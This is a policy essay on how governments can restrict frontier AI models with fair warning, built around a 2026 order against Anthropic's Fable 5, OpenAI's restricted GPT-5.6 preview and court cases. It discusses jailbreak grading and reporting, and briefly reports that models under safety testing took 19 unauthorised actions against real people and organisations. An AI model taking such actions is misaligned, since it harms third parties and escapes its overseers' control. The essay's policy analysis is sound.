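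The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can go further and suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days, for example when it doubts what the company has told the public. It gives no warning, because a warning would let insiders sell first. The suspension ends automatically, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep renewing one on the same facts. In that case the agency had issued back-to-back orders for more than a year. Ten business days would have covered nearly all of the 18 days that the June order lasted, but Anthropic's customers would have known the latest possible end date from the start.

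Bank regulators have had the most practice at acting suddenly without hurting customers. When a bank is close to failing, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, invites possible buyers to bid, and they must promise to keep the sale secret. On a Friday, after the branches close, the bank's regulator shuts it and hands it to the FDIC. Staff spend the weekend transferring accounts, and on Monday the branches usually reopen under the buyer's name. Depositors get no notice, and those with insured deposits typically lose nothing. The FDIC protects them by arranging a replacement bank in advance.

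The Friday timetable depends on secrecy, and regulators abandon it when secrecy fails. They closed Washington Mutual on a Thursday evening in September 2008, after a run on its deposits and press leaks about its sale. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed it the next morning without waiting for the end of business. The Fed released its minutes early for the same reason, since delay after the news is out helps only the people who heard it first.

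### Britain's rule for sudden tax changes

If a government announces that it will close a tax loophole next month, people rush to use it this month, which the British call "forestalling". Governments usually prevent this by making the change effective from the moment of the announcement and passing the law afterwards. Taxpayers dislike such backdating, so in 2011 the British government limited the practice in a protocol, which HM Treasury's *Tackling tax avoidance* prints in full.

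Under the protocol, ministers will normally make such a change outside the annual Budget only if public revenue would otherwise be at significant risk, significant new information has revealed the risk or its size, and immediate action should prevent significant losses. They must limit the change to the identified risk and deal with anything wider on a slower timetable. A change in the tax authority's own view of what the law means counts as new information only if a court ruling prompted it. Changes that apply from a date before the announcement are to be "wholly exceptional".

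The protocol also covers how the government tells people. A minister usually makes a written statement to Parliament before 2 p.m., with enough technical detail to give clear warning. Draft legislation follows as soon as practicable, and if it isn't ready that day, officials publish a detailed note with the reasons. The government consults on whether the draft would work, but not on whether to act. It may also consult a few people in confidence beforehand if that won't cause forestalling. A standing forum of tax professionals reviews how ministers use the protocol.

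Several of these safeguards, including the 2 p.m. deadline and the limit on scope, came from public consultation on the first draft. Most of the eight organisations that responded thought the balance was about right, though some wanted tighter criteria. The word "normally" gives ministers wide discretion. In February 2012, less than a year after adopting the protocol, the government closed a bank's tax-avoidance scheme and backdated the change to the previous December, saying that £500 million was at stake.

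The protocol would work well for frontier models because it allows immediate action without making it routine. Under its standards, there was a reasonable case for issuing the June order quickly, since Amazon's report was new information. The order's scope would have been harder to justify, because the reported bypass was in Fable 5's safeguards but the order also covered Mythos 5, which already had a short list of approved users. The Commerce Department also could not have used its new reading of "export" to justify acting quickly.

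### When the restriction is itself market news

An order against a major AI company can move share prices as much as a rate decision does. Anthropic was not listed in June, but Amazon and Google, which have invested in it and resell its models, were. Anthropic is now preparing to list, and people can already bet on news about it. In November 2026, bettors on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave about a two-in-three chance to a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, though they had staked only about $320,000.

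US law doesn't require a listed company to publish every important fact immediately. The company must report certain events to the SEC within four business days, but government orders as such aren't on the list. Exchange rules also call for prompt disclosure of important news, the company can't mislead investors, and insiders who know about an order can't trade until it is public. When a company sells new shares, however, it must tell buyers everything important, so if Anthropic received a secret order during its share sale, it would have to disclose the order or delay the sale.

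Nvidia's experience suggests that a listed developer could keep advance notice of a restriction secret for a few days, but that several weeks would be difficult. Nvidia received its first export-control letter on August 26, 2022, and disclosed it five days later. It received another on April 9, 2025, and disclosed it six days later. Its shares fell about 7% or more the day after each disclosure. A company hit by a cyberattack can delay its report to the SEC for 30 days, and sometimes longer, if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would threaten national security or public safety. Congress or the SEC could create a similar delay for model restrictions, but it would help only while the model was still running.

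Warning customers privately can also break disclosure rules. A listed company is not allowed to give important news early to investment professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, unless they agree to keep it confidential. A big bank may be both a customer that needs time to switch models and a trader in the developer's shares. The developer can still warn the bank's technical staff, but it should get a confidentiality agreement first.

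### Adapting the methods to frontier models

A government could copy the Fed's calendar by announcing routine decisions about frontier models only at a set hour on set days. Companies would know when a restriction might come, and an announcement on any other day would signal an emergency. But a problem would have to wait until the next decision day. With a monthly calendar, a problem found at a random moment would wait 15 days on average and cause 30 units of harm, at the 2 units a day assumed for a minor flaw in the lead-time formula. With a weekly calendar, it would wait 3.5 days and cause 7 units. Customers couldn't use the wait to prepare because they wouldn't know a restriction was coming. A weekly calendar therefore seems better than a monthly one, but the government shouldn't wait for either when the danger is serious.

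The content of these decisions would be harder to keep secret than the Fed's. Everyone knows the Fed will discuss interest rates, so holding a meeting reveals nothing new. If only one company had launched a model since the last decision day, everyone would know which model was under review. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing a result for every covered model each time, including those they don't restrict.

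Keeping a log of insiders takes little work. Under European Union rules on market abuse, listed companies must keep a list of everyone who has inside information, including when each person got it. In June, a similar list would already have been long by the time Anthropic was added, since at least six other companies had discussed its model with officials. A log makes people more careful and gives investigators somewhere to start, but it would not have recorded a phone call like Lacker's. Telling fewer people probably helps more. The developer has to tell the engineers who can switch the model off, but its sales staff and most of its customers can wait for the public announcement.

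The June letter arrived on a Friday, after the US stock market had closed. The resemblance to the timing of a bank closure was probably accidental, since officials had first demanded a shutdown while the market was still open. A weekend shutdown gives business customers two quieter days to test a substitute, but fewer of their engineers are at work, and a global service has users awake at any hour.

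The FDIC's more useful practice is preparing a replacement in advance. Before the cut-off, a developer could set its servers to send requests for the restricted model to an older one. Anthropic already does something similar with requests that Fable 5's safeguards flag. Some software would still break and some answers would get worse, but for most customers this would be better than an error message. The switch would also require only hours of private notice to one company, rather than weeks of public notice to thousands of customers.

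Trading halts offer a possible model for the hours between a worrying report and a decision. The developer could freeze new accounts and bulk querying for everyone while testers check the report, then lift the freeze at a stated time unless officials extend it. Exchanges halt trading so often that a halt carries little stigma, but the first freeze on a frontier model would probably cause alarm, and attackers might take it as a sign that there is something to exploit.

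The government should publish its decision the minute the model is shut off. In June it left the announcement to Anthropic and the press. A short official notice could state which model is affected, who loses access, what they may still do and when the restriction will be reviewed, without explaining how the flaw works. Cloud companies that resell the model need earlier notice so they have time to act. A lock-up would work poorly here because nobody can shut another company's engineers in a room without phones, so an hour or two of notice is safer than a day.

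### Where the comparison breaks down

A trader who gets a leaked rate decision makes money at the expense of other traders. Investigators can trace the trades, and courts can order the trader to give up the profit. A hostile user who hears that access to a model is about to close gets a last chance to use it. Exploits and copied answers can't be taken back, and if the user is a foreign lab buying through a reseller, there may be nobody within reach to prosecute.

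Publishing a rate decision ends the danger that someone will trade on it early, because advance knowledge is worthless once everyone has it. Publishing an order against an AI model ends the rush to use the model only if it is shut off at the same moment. Publishing the reasons for the order can create a new danger if other models share the flaw that prompted it.

Knowing only the date of a decision helps a lab that is copying a model much more than it helps a trader, who also has to know whether the news is good or bad before betting on it. Labs such as MiniMax can redirect their copying within a day, and a public decision date would tell them how long they have left. A public calendar therefore suits decisions about unreleased models, which outsiders can't query, better than decisions about models already in use.

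Officials restricting a hosted model have one advantage over the Fed. Bernile and colleagues had to infer leaks from 16 years of trading records, but a developer sees every request as it arrives. If word gets out, the developer can spot accounts that suddenly speed up and close them the same day. Once someone downloads open weights, the developer can't see how they are used. Regulators could still close Silicon Valley Bank the morning after the run, but officials can't shut off a model once someone has posted its weights.

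## Talks before an order: early access, requests and shared evidence

Talks before release should warn both sides before any customer depends on the model, because the developer can tell officials what it can do and officials can tell the developer what worries them. In practice, the companies have given more warning than they have received. OpenAI spent about a month briefing the US government on GPT-5.6, but officials asked for tight limits only days before the launch.

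### The June 2 executive order

President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review process, including classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The tests cover only hacking, so the order would not cover a model whose main danger was helping people make biological weapons.

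A developer can ask the government whether the order will cover a model it is still building. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The order calls for appropriate terms on confidentiality, security, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but leaves the agencies to write them.

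Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to trusted partners, so the public would wait longer than 30 days. News reports usually describe the period as coming before public release. Lawyers at the US firm Skadden read the order as putting it before the partner release, and suggest that developers allow for the access period in their release schedules (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The 30 days are also a maximum. The order sets no deadline for officials to raise a problem and leaves open what happens if they find one. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they could withhold a worrying result.

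A classified threshold can still give a developer useful warning, because it can learn privately and early whether its model is covered. That may help it more than a vague public standard would. But customers and investors get no such warning, and a small developer may not have staff with the security clearances needed to discuss the tests.

The order's best-known clause only prevents officials from reading the section on frontier models as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials can still use other laws, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce therefore did not break the order when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days later, although developers could reasonably have expected less restrictive treatment. The order also gives companies no enforceable rights. A developer could share a model for a month, hear no complaint and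 still receive an immediate order, and it could not sue for breach of the process.

Levi and colleagues note that the order contains no penalty for refusing to take part, but that a company that refuses might find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner.

### Testing agreements with five developers

CAISI was testing models well before the order. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

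According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI tests models before and after release, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the tests can be held in classified settings.

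These terms would have suited the dispute over Fable 5. Amazon's finding concerned a released model, Anthropic had an agreement, and the Commerce Department had made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact". Yet cabinet-level officials made the calls on June 12, and there is no public sign that CAISI tested the finding before the order. The announcement of the agreements had already disappeared from the government's website in May, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to a Reuters story in ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

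### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI was discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration before the order against Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings with the White House in early June. OpenAI wrote that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities", which could mean anything from a demonstration to full use by government testers.

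The request became public on Thursday, June 25, when The Information reported it, but OpenAI must have received it by Wednesday. That day, according to the report, Altman told staff that the company would start with a limited preview because the government had asked for one. He also discussed the model on Wednesday with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, a source told Axios. OpenAI launched the preview on Friday for about 20 companies. It had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the group to be so small or the government to approve each customer.

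OpenAI described the government's role differently to its staff and to the public. In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public post referred only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives the company's account that it sent names and officials gave feedback. If companies on the list needed favourable feedback to get access, the government was approving them.

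The source who spoke to Axios said the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI reported that the strongest version, Sol, was competitive with the first Mythos on one test of hacking skill while producing about a third as much text. But it rated Sol below the "critical" level on its own risk scale. Given the code of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Officials could accept all of this and still want to check the model, since a model that can't build a whole attack alone can help a skilled person build one.

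CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that all three versions would go on general release two days later. The preview lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for.

OpenAI complied but argued that this process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limits because it saw them as the fastest route to a wide release while the government worked on a repeatable process. After a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

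### Whether a request gives more warning than an order

The restriction on GPT-5.6 was much gentler on users than the one on Fable, but mainly because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale. The government's first demand on June 12, that Anthropic take its models down within 90 minutes, was also legally a request, and it was as abrupt as the order that followed.

A long relationship also does not guarantee warning. Anthropic says it had worked with the government for about ten weeks on the approach behind the June 2 order. OpenAI briefed officials for about a month and learned only in the last days how tight the limits would be. Lutnick's question about whether everyone had tested the model was fair, but officials could have settled it in early June. Early access gives a developer warning only if officials have to raise their concerns by a set date.

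A request leaves more room to bargain than an order. OpenAI could propose customers, and the list could grow without anyone amending a legal document. It could also have refused, but it had seen the government shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, and officials might have responded to a refusal with a letter like the one Anthropic received.

The company and its customers lose some protection in exchange. The June order against Anthropic was flawed, but it had a signature, a legal basis that lawyers could dispute, a procedure for licence applications and a date on which it ended, and a customer was able to sue over it. OpenAI's customers had no published document to challenge, and a firm that officials left off the list could not appeal, because the White House said nobody had made a decision. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, had called the government's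 use of existing legal powers "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and now criticises it, calls the system "informal" licensing without consistent rules.

Developers lose less legal protection than it seems when they get an informal request instead of an order, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual court review. But it is also easier for officials to make an informal request without thinking it through. They could fix much of this with a short written request that names the office making it, gives the reason and any legal authority, and says when the request lapses. Writing it would take an hour and would not make the request binding.

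### The framework that the White House kept private

In early July the administration seemed to be planning an announcement. *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the voluntary standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could have access. The order's 60-day period ended on August 1. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, and the next day it briefed a group of companies without publishing the text.

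Accounts differ on how much the companies had seen. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported on the day of the briefing that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both could be right if the draft was vague or had changed since.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Several officials from different agencies conduct the review, and no single office is in charge. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access.

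The security rules have a sound basis. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that in July, during hacking tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. A model handed over without its safeguards is more dangerous than the one its developer sells. But if the limits on employees also cover the engineers who repair safeguards, those limits will slow repairs, as the June order did when it shut out Anthropic's foreign staff.

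Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers then examine something like the final product, but the developer has less time to fix what they find. Suppose testers are equally likely to find a serious problem on any day of a 30-day review before launch, and the fix takes 18 days, as long as the dispute over Fable 5 lasted. A problem found in the first 12 days does not delay the launch, and the average delay across all problems is 5.4 days. If the developer submits the model only 14 days before launch, every problem causes a delay, and the average is 11 days. A developer could avoid much of this delay by submitting an early version for tests of ability and a near-final one for tests of safeguards.

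The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Early talks matter most for these models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. The framework reportedly states that it does not restrict open models after release, which makes sense for the same reason. But it is unclear whether American developers of open models could use the process before release. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights are unsure whether they can submit their models, and that some people argue the exclusion may push customers towards "government-approved" closed models.

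Critics with different views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" and wrote that the country can't regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually wants lighter rules, saw "a behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" emerging. Smaller developers feared that a few large companies would shape the market in private.

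The White House official who defended the decision to Axios said only that officials did not have to "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified. A better argument is that publishing the tests would let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold and would show hostile states which abilities worry the US most. Companies may also speak more frankly in private.

These arguments justify keeping the tests and each company's results secret, but not the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing which office receives a model, how long the review lasts or how a company can contest a finding. The government could publish those details, which a new developer or a hospital choosing a supplier most needs, and keep the rest in a classified annex.

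It is also unclear how much companies have used the framework. Google gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, but the framework was not yet finished. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) describes as its first model at the critical level for hacking. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company slowed the release to add safety tests, began with a limited set of organisations and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This resembles the staged release in the June 2 order, but OpenAI presented it as its own decision. Later that month OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

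These cases show that a developer may delay a model without being ordered to, which makes sudden government action less necessary. They don't show whether officials gave any warning or asked for any change. The framework does not seem to have replaced informal requests, since the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn to hold models back from British testers.

### Who calls whom, and with what evidence

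Anthropic's June 30 post, *Redeploying Fable 5*, lists the parts of the government it had been working with: two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department including CAISI, and national security agencies. Any of them might have raised a concern about Fable 5, and the company would have struggled to know whose view was final. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are covered, while NIST's announcement makes CAISI the main contact. The simplest fix is for the government to name one duty officer who can speak for all of these bodies at any hour, and for each developer to name someone with the authority to switch a model off. On June 12 the government couldn't at first reach Anthropic's chief executive, and a deputy with that authority would have saved both sides time.

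Anthropic has since promised to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and to tell the government quickly about significant ones. It also promised to share its reports on misuse before publishing them and to join the clearinghouse created by the June 2 order. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws in ordinary software and the distribution of fixes. It does not directly handle jailbreaks, but it could pass on flaws that a jailbroken model finds. The government has not publicly promised to tell developers what it knows in return. If companies come to expect that a candid report may lead to an overnight shutdown, they will have a reason to investigate less eagerly or report later.

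When officials contact a developer about a problem, the developer needs enough information to reproduce it. For a jailbreak, that means the exact prompts, the model version, the outputs and the reason officials think those outputs are dangerous. If the finding came from another company, officials can share all of this without revealing an intelligence source. If the NSA has added its own analysis, cleared staff at the developer can read it in a classified setting, which the CAISI agreements already support. Suspicions about a foreign group are harder to share because the evidence might expose how the government learned of the group, but officials could often still give the developer a list of accounts to examine.

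*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes something close to this. CAISI and the NSA would receive every report of a new jailbreak, reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, and test whether it works on other companies' models. They would then grade the danger, inform the rest of the government and decide what to publish. Depending on the grade, the government could ask for a patch, limit access to verified users or cut off public access. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead, so that officials would already know the basics when a crisis came.

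### Grading a jailbreak

Developers and officials cannot agree on how to respond to a flaw if they disagree about how serious it is. Ordinary software has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores each flaw by severity. AI had no equivalent in June. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. CNAS had suggested a similar set of measures a few days earlier.

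| What it measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can do that existing tools don't allow | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different tasks the technique works for | Breadth | Universality |
| How little skill and effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How easily people can obtain the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |
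| Whether it works for one reply, a conversation or long independent work | No separate measure | Depth |

Anthropic's scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score the four measures and add up the scores. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 however easy or widespread it is. Assessors can raise the final level if the formula underestimates the danger, for example because no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

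The capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

On Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would also score zero, since weaker public models could do the same things. The scale deserves some suspicion because one party to the dispute wrote it and it supports that party's view. But the principle is reasonable, and it matches h in the lead-time formula, which counts only harm that people could not do as easily with another model. Its weakness is that it grades each model against the others. If several public models can already help with serious attacks, a jailbreak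 that lets one more model do so scores zero, although officials might sensibly want to restrict them all.

A technique also scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is public. Officials who receive a report privately therefore have more time than they may think, provided nobody leaks it and other people can't easily find the same technique. Telling the press that a model has a dangerous flaw shortens that time.

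Anthropic still presented the scale as an early draft in late November, so the industry does not yet seem to have an agreed standard. Even with a score, people could disagree about how much a jailbreak helps an expert, but they would know which measure they disagree about, and testers could check that one first.

### How long to allow for a fix

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker privately and publish the details after a set period. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, allows 90, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. In 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. It keeps the technical details private, so customers learn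 that a fix is coming without attackers learning much they can use.

Developers of hosted models should need far less than 90 days, because they don't have to wait for millions of people to install a patch. Anthropic took at most 18 days to train and test its new classifier and agree on it with the government, so a week or two seems enough for a moderate jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those that attackers are using against power grids or banks, Anthropic says it would start temporary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

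Temporary measures can make it safer for a government to give a developer a deadline. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless to leave a margin around the dangerous ones, and it can widen that margin while engineers work on a precise fix. Users would see more refusals in the meantime, but they would keep access to the model. The developer could also send all security-related requests to an older model.

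Both sides also need to agree on what counts as fixed. In June, officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic considers probably impossible for any model. A workable test is whether the reported technique and its obvious variants now fail, say, 99 times out of 100, as checked by CAISI. The time allowed for a fix should start when the developer receives evidence it can reproduce, since otherwise officials could let it run out after only a vague phone call. If the company has been warned this way and misses the deadline without a good reason, the case for an immediate order becomes much stronger.

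### When the complaint comes from a rival

Amazon invests in Anthropic, resells its models and develops its own, and other companies also complained to officials that week. Their reports may have been sincere. Rivals and large customers are often best able to find a flaw, so a government that ignored them would lose some of its best warnings. But a competitor that can get a model withdrawn with a phone call has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

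Officials can reduce the risk with little effort by asking the reporting company to declare its commercial interests and hand over its evidence in writing. They should also ask whether it has told the developer, as Amazon promptly did. Testers can then run the same technique on the reporting company's own models. If it works on those too, the flaw is either not very serious or common to the industry, in which case restricting one developer makes little sense. A company that knows its own models will face the same test has less reason to complain about trivial flaws.

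In an emergency, officials may have to act before finishing these checks, but they can still record who contacted them and when, and give the developer that record afterwards. The public timeline of June 11 and 12 comes mostly from unnamed sources in news reports, which is a poor basis for judging whether Amazon's concern or a competitor's interest drove the decision.

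## Hearings, time limits and courts after an immediate order

When officials shut off a model before checking the evidence, a mistake does customers more harm each day until someone corrects it. In other fields, US law often lets officials act first if they hold a hearing soon afterwards. No law clearly required a hearing after the June letter, and the Commerce Department withdrew the letter after 18 days. Two courts did rule on the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but they disagreed about whether the government should have heard the company first.

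### When a hearing can wait

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law". To decide what that requires, courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped. Judges weigh the private interest at stake against the government's interest, including the cost and delay of extra procedure. They also ask how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much additional safeguards would help. Eldridge lost because officials had given him their reasons and let him reply in writing before the payments stopped, and he could have had a full hearing afterwards.

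Urgency can justify postponing the whole hearing until after the government acts. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy food its inspectors considered rotten without first hearing from the owner, who could sue later if the inspectors were wrong. But the later hearing has to be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing. It still ruled against the state because the law didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

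How soon a developer should get a hearing depends on how long the restriction lasts. A hearing after a month is quick for a two-year ban, but a two-week ban would already be over.

### Why neither protection clearly covered the June letter

Section 558(c) of the APA gives licence holders more specific protection. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify doing so, and give the holder a chance to show that it complies or to start complying. The APA's definition of a licence covers almost any form of official permission. An agency can skip these steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". Officials who believed that Fable 5 was helping people build cyber weapons would have relied on the safety exception.

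They did not need it in June. The export-control exemption from the APA extends to section 558. Anthropic also had no licence to lose, because its models had not needed one until the letter created the requirement. A company that needs official permission to sell a product therefore normally gets a written warning before losing that permission, while a company that never needed permission can lose much of its market overnight. Many developers oppose a licensing system for AI, but a system under the ordinary APA would give them this protection.

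Congress cannot exempt an agency from the Constitution, so Anthropic could still have argued that it was denied due process. It would have had to show that the government took away liberty or property. Courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, and on paper the letter restricted only exports. Anthropic's best precedent is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), in which the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects it had already bought. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should first have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. Anthropic was likewise already selling Fable 5 when the order came. The government would have replied that the danger was too urgent for it to give Anthropic that chance first, and no court has decided the point.

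Customers have a weaker claim to a hearing than the developer does. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's certification, so residents who relied on public funding would probably have to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no constitutional right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. A hospital or law firm that loses a model because of an order to its developer is in much the same position.

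### The February ultimatum

The Pentagon dispute began over contract terms. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it must allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would immediately label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies.

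Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation. He also barred military contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with Anthropic, effective immediately.

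Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic received formal notice by email on March 4. The letter, dated March 3, said the designation was already in force and gave the company 30 days to appeal.

Anthropic therefore had three days' warning, far more than it got in June. But the ultimatum was about contract terms, while the official justification for the designation was that Anthropic might sabotage or disable its own models. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the company knew the government objected to its terms but had no chance to answer the factual basis for the designation. Anthropic learned that basis only in the lawsuit. An ultimatum gives a company time to decide whether to give in, but no chance to correct findings it hasn't seen.

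The phase-out also gave users less time than it seemed to. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for federal agencies, suspended all Anthropic models on the day of the president's post. The government's personnel office blocked Claude "effective immediately", and the Treasury removed it within a week. On March 2 the health department told staff to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. Ideally, they would have done this before the decision to stop using it. Few agency heads will use a full compliance period when the president has just called the supplier a danger to American lives. The Pentagon, which relied on Claude in military operations, set itself a limit of 180 days.

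### Two statutes on advance notice

The government relied on two laws, each with its own procedure and court. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, describes the use of one, section 3252 of title 10, as unprecedented. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems without notifying it first, but the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. Companies can challenge the designation in a federal trial court.

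The other law, section 4713 of title 41, normally requires the agency to notify the supplier and let it respond before deciding. But an agency head can postpone this if "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority". Officials must then give notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable after addressing the urgent national security interest". A supplier has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9.

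The delayed-notice clause rightly allows urgency to postpone a hearing but not to cancel it. Its weakness is that it sets no number of days. The duty also begins only after the agency has dealt with the urgent interest, and the agency itself is best placed to say when that has happened.

### The California judgment

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She also held that the government had denied the company due process, which is the holding relevant to notice.

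Anthropic first had to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. Damage to reputation alone is not enough, so courts ask whether the government also took away a legal right or status, a test lawyers call "stigma-plus". Anthropic met this test because the government had officially labelled it a national security risk and barred it from competing for federal work. The June letter fits the test less well because it named two models and did not call anyone an adversary, though it did change what the company could lawfully sell.

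The judge then applied *Mathews*, which requires a hearing before a final deprivation unless the situation is urgent. Her example of urgency was freezing the assets of a suspected terrorist group, where a warning would let the group move its money. The Pentagon had shown no similar urgency. It tested each Claude model before using it and controlled when it installed the next one, so it could hear Anthropic's reply before acting on its fears about future versions. On March 4, the day the notice arrived, a senior official was still emailing Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

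She also found that a hearing would probably have exposed a mistake in the Pentagon's four-page risk memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the model is running on the department's systems. The official who wrote the memo repeated the warning in a court statement on March 17, then left it out of his next statement a week later. A few days' notice and a phone call between engineers could have settled this in February.

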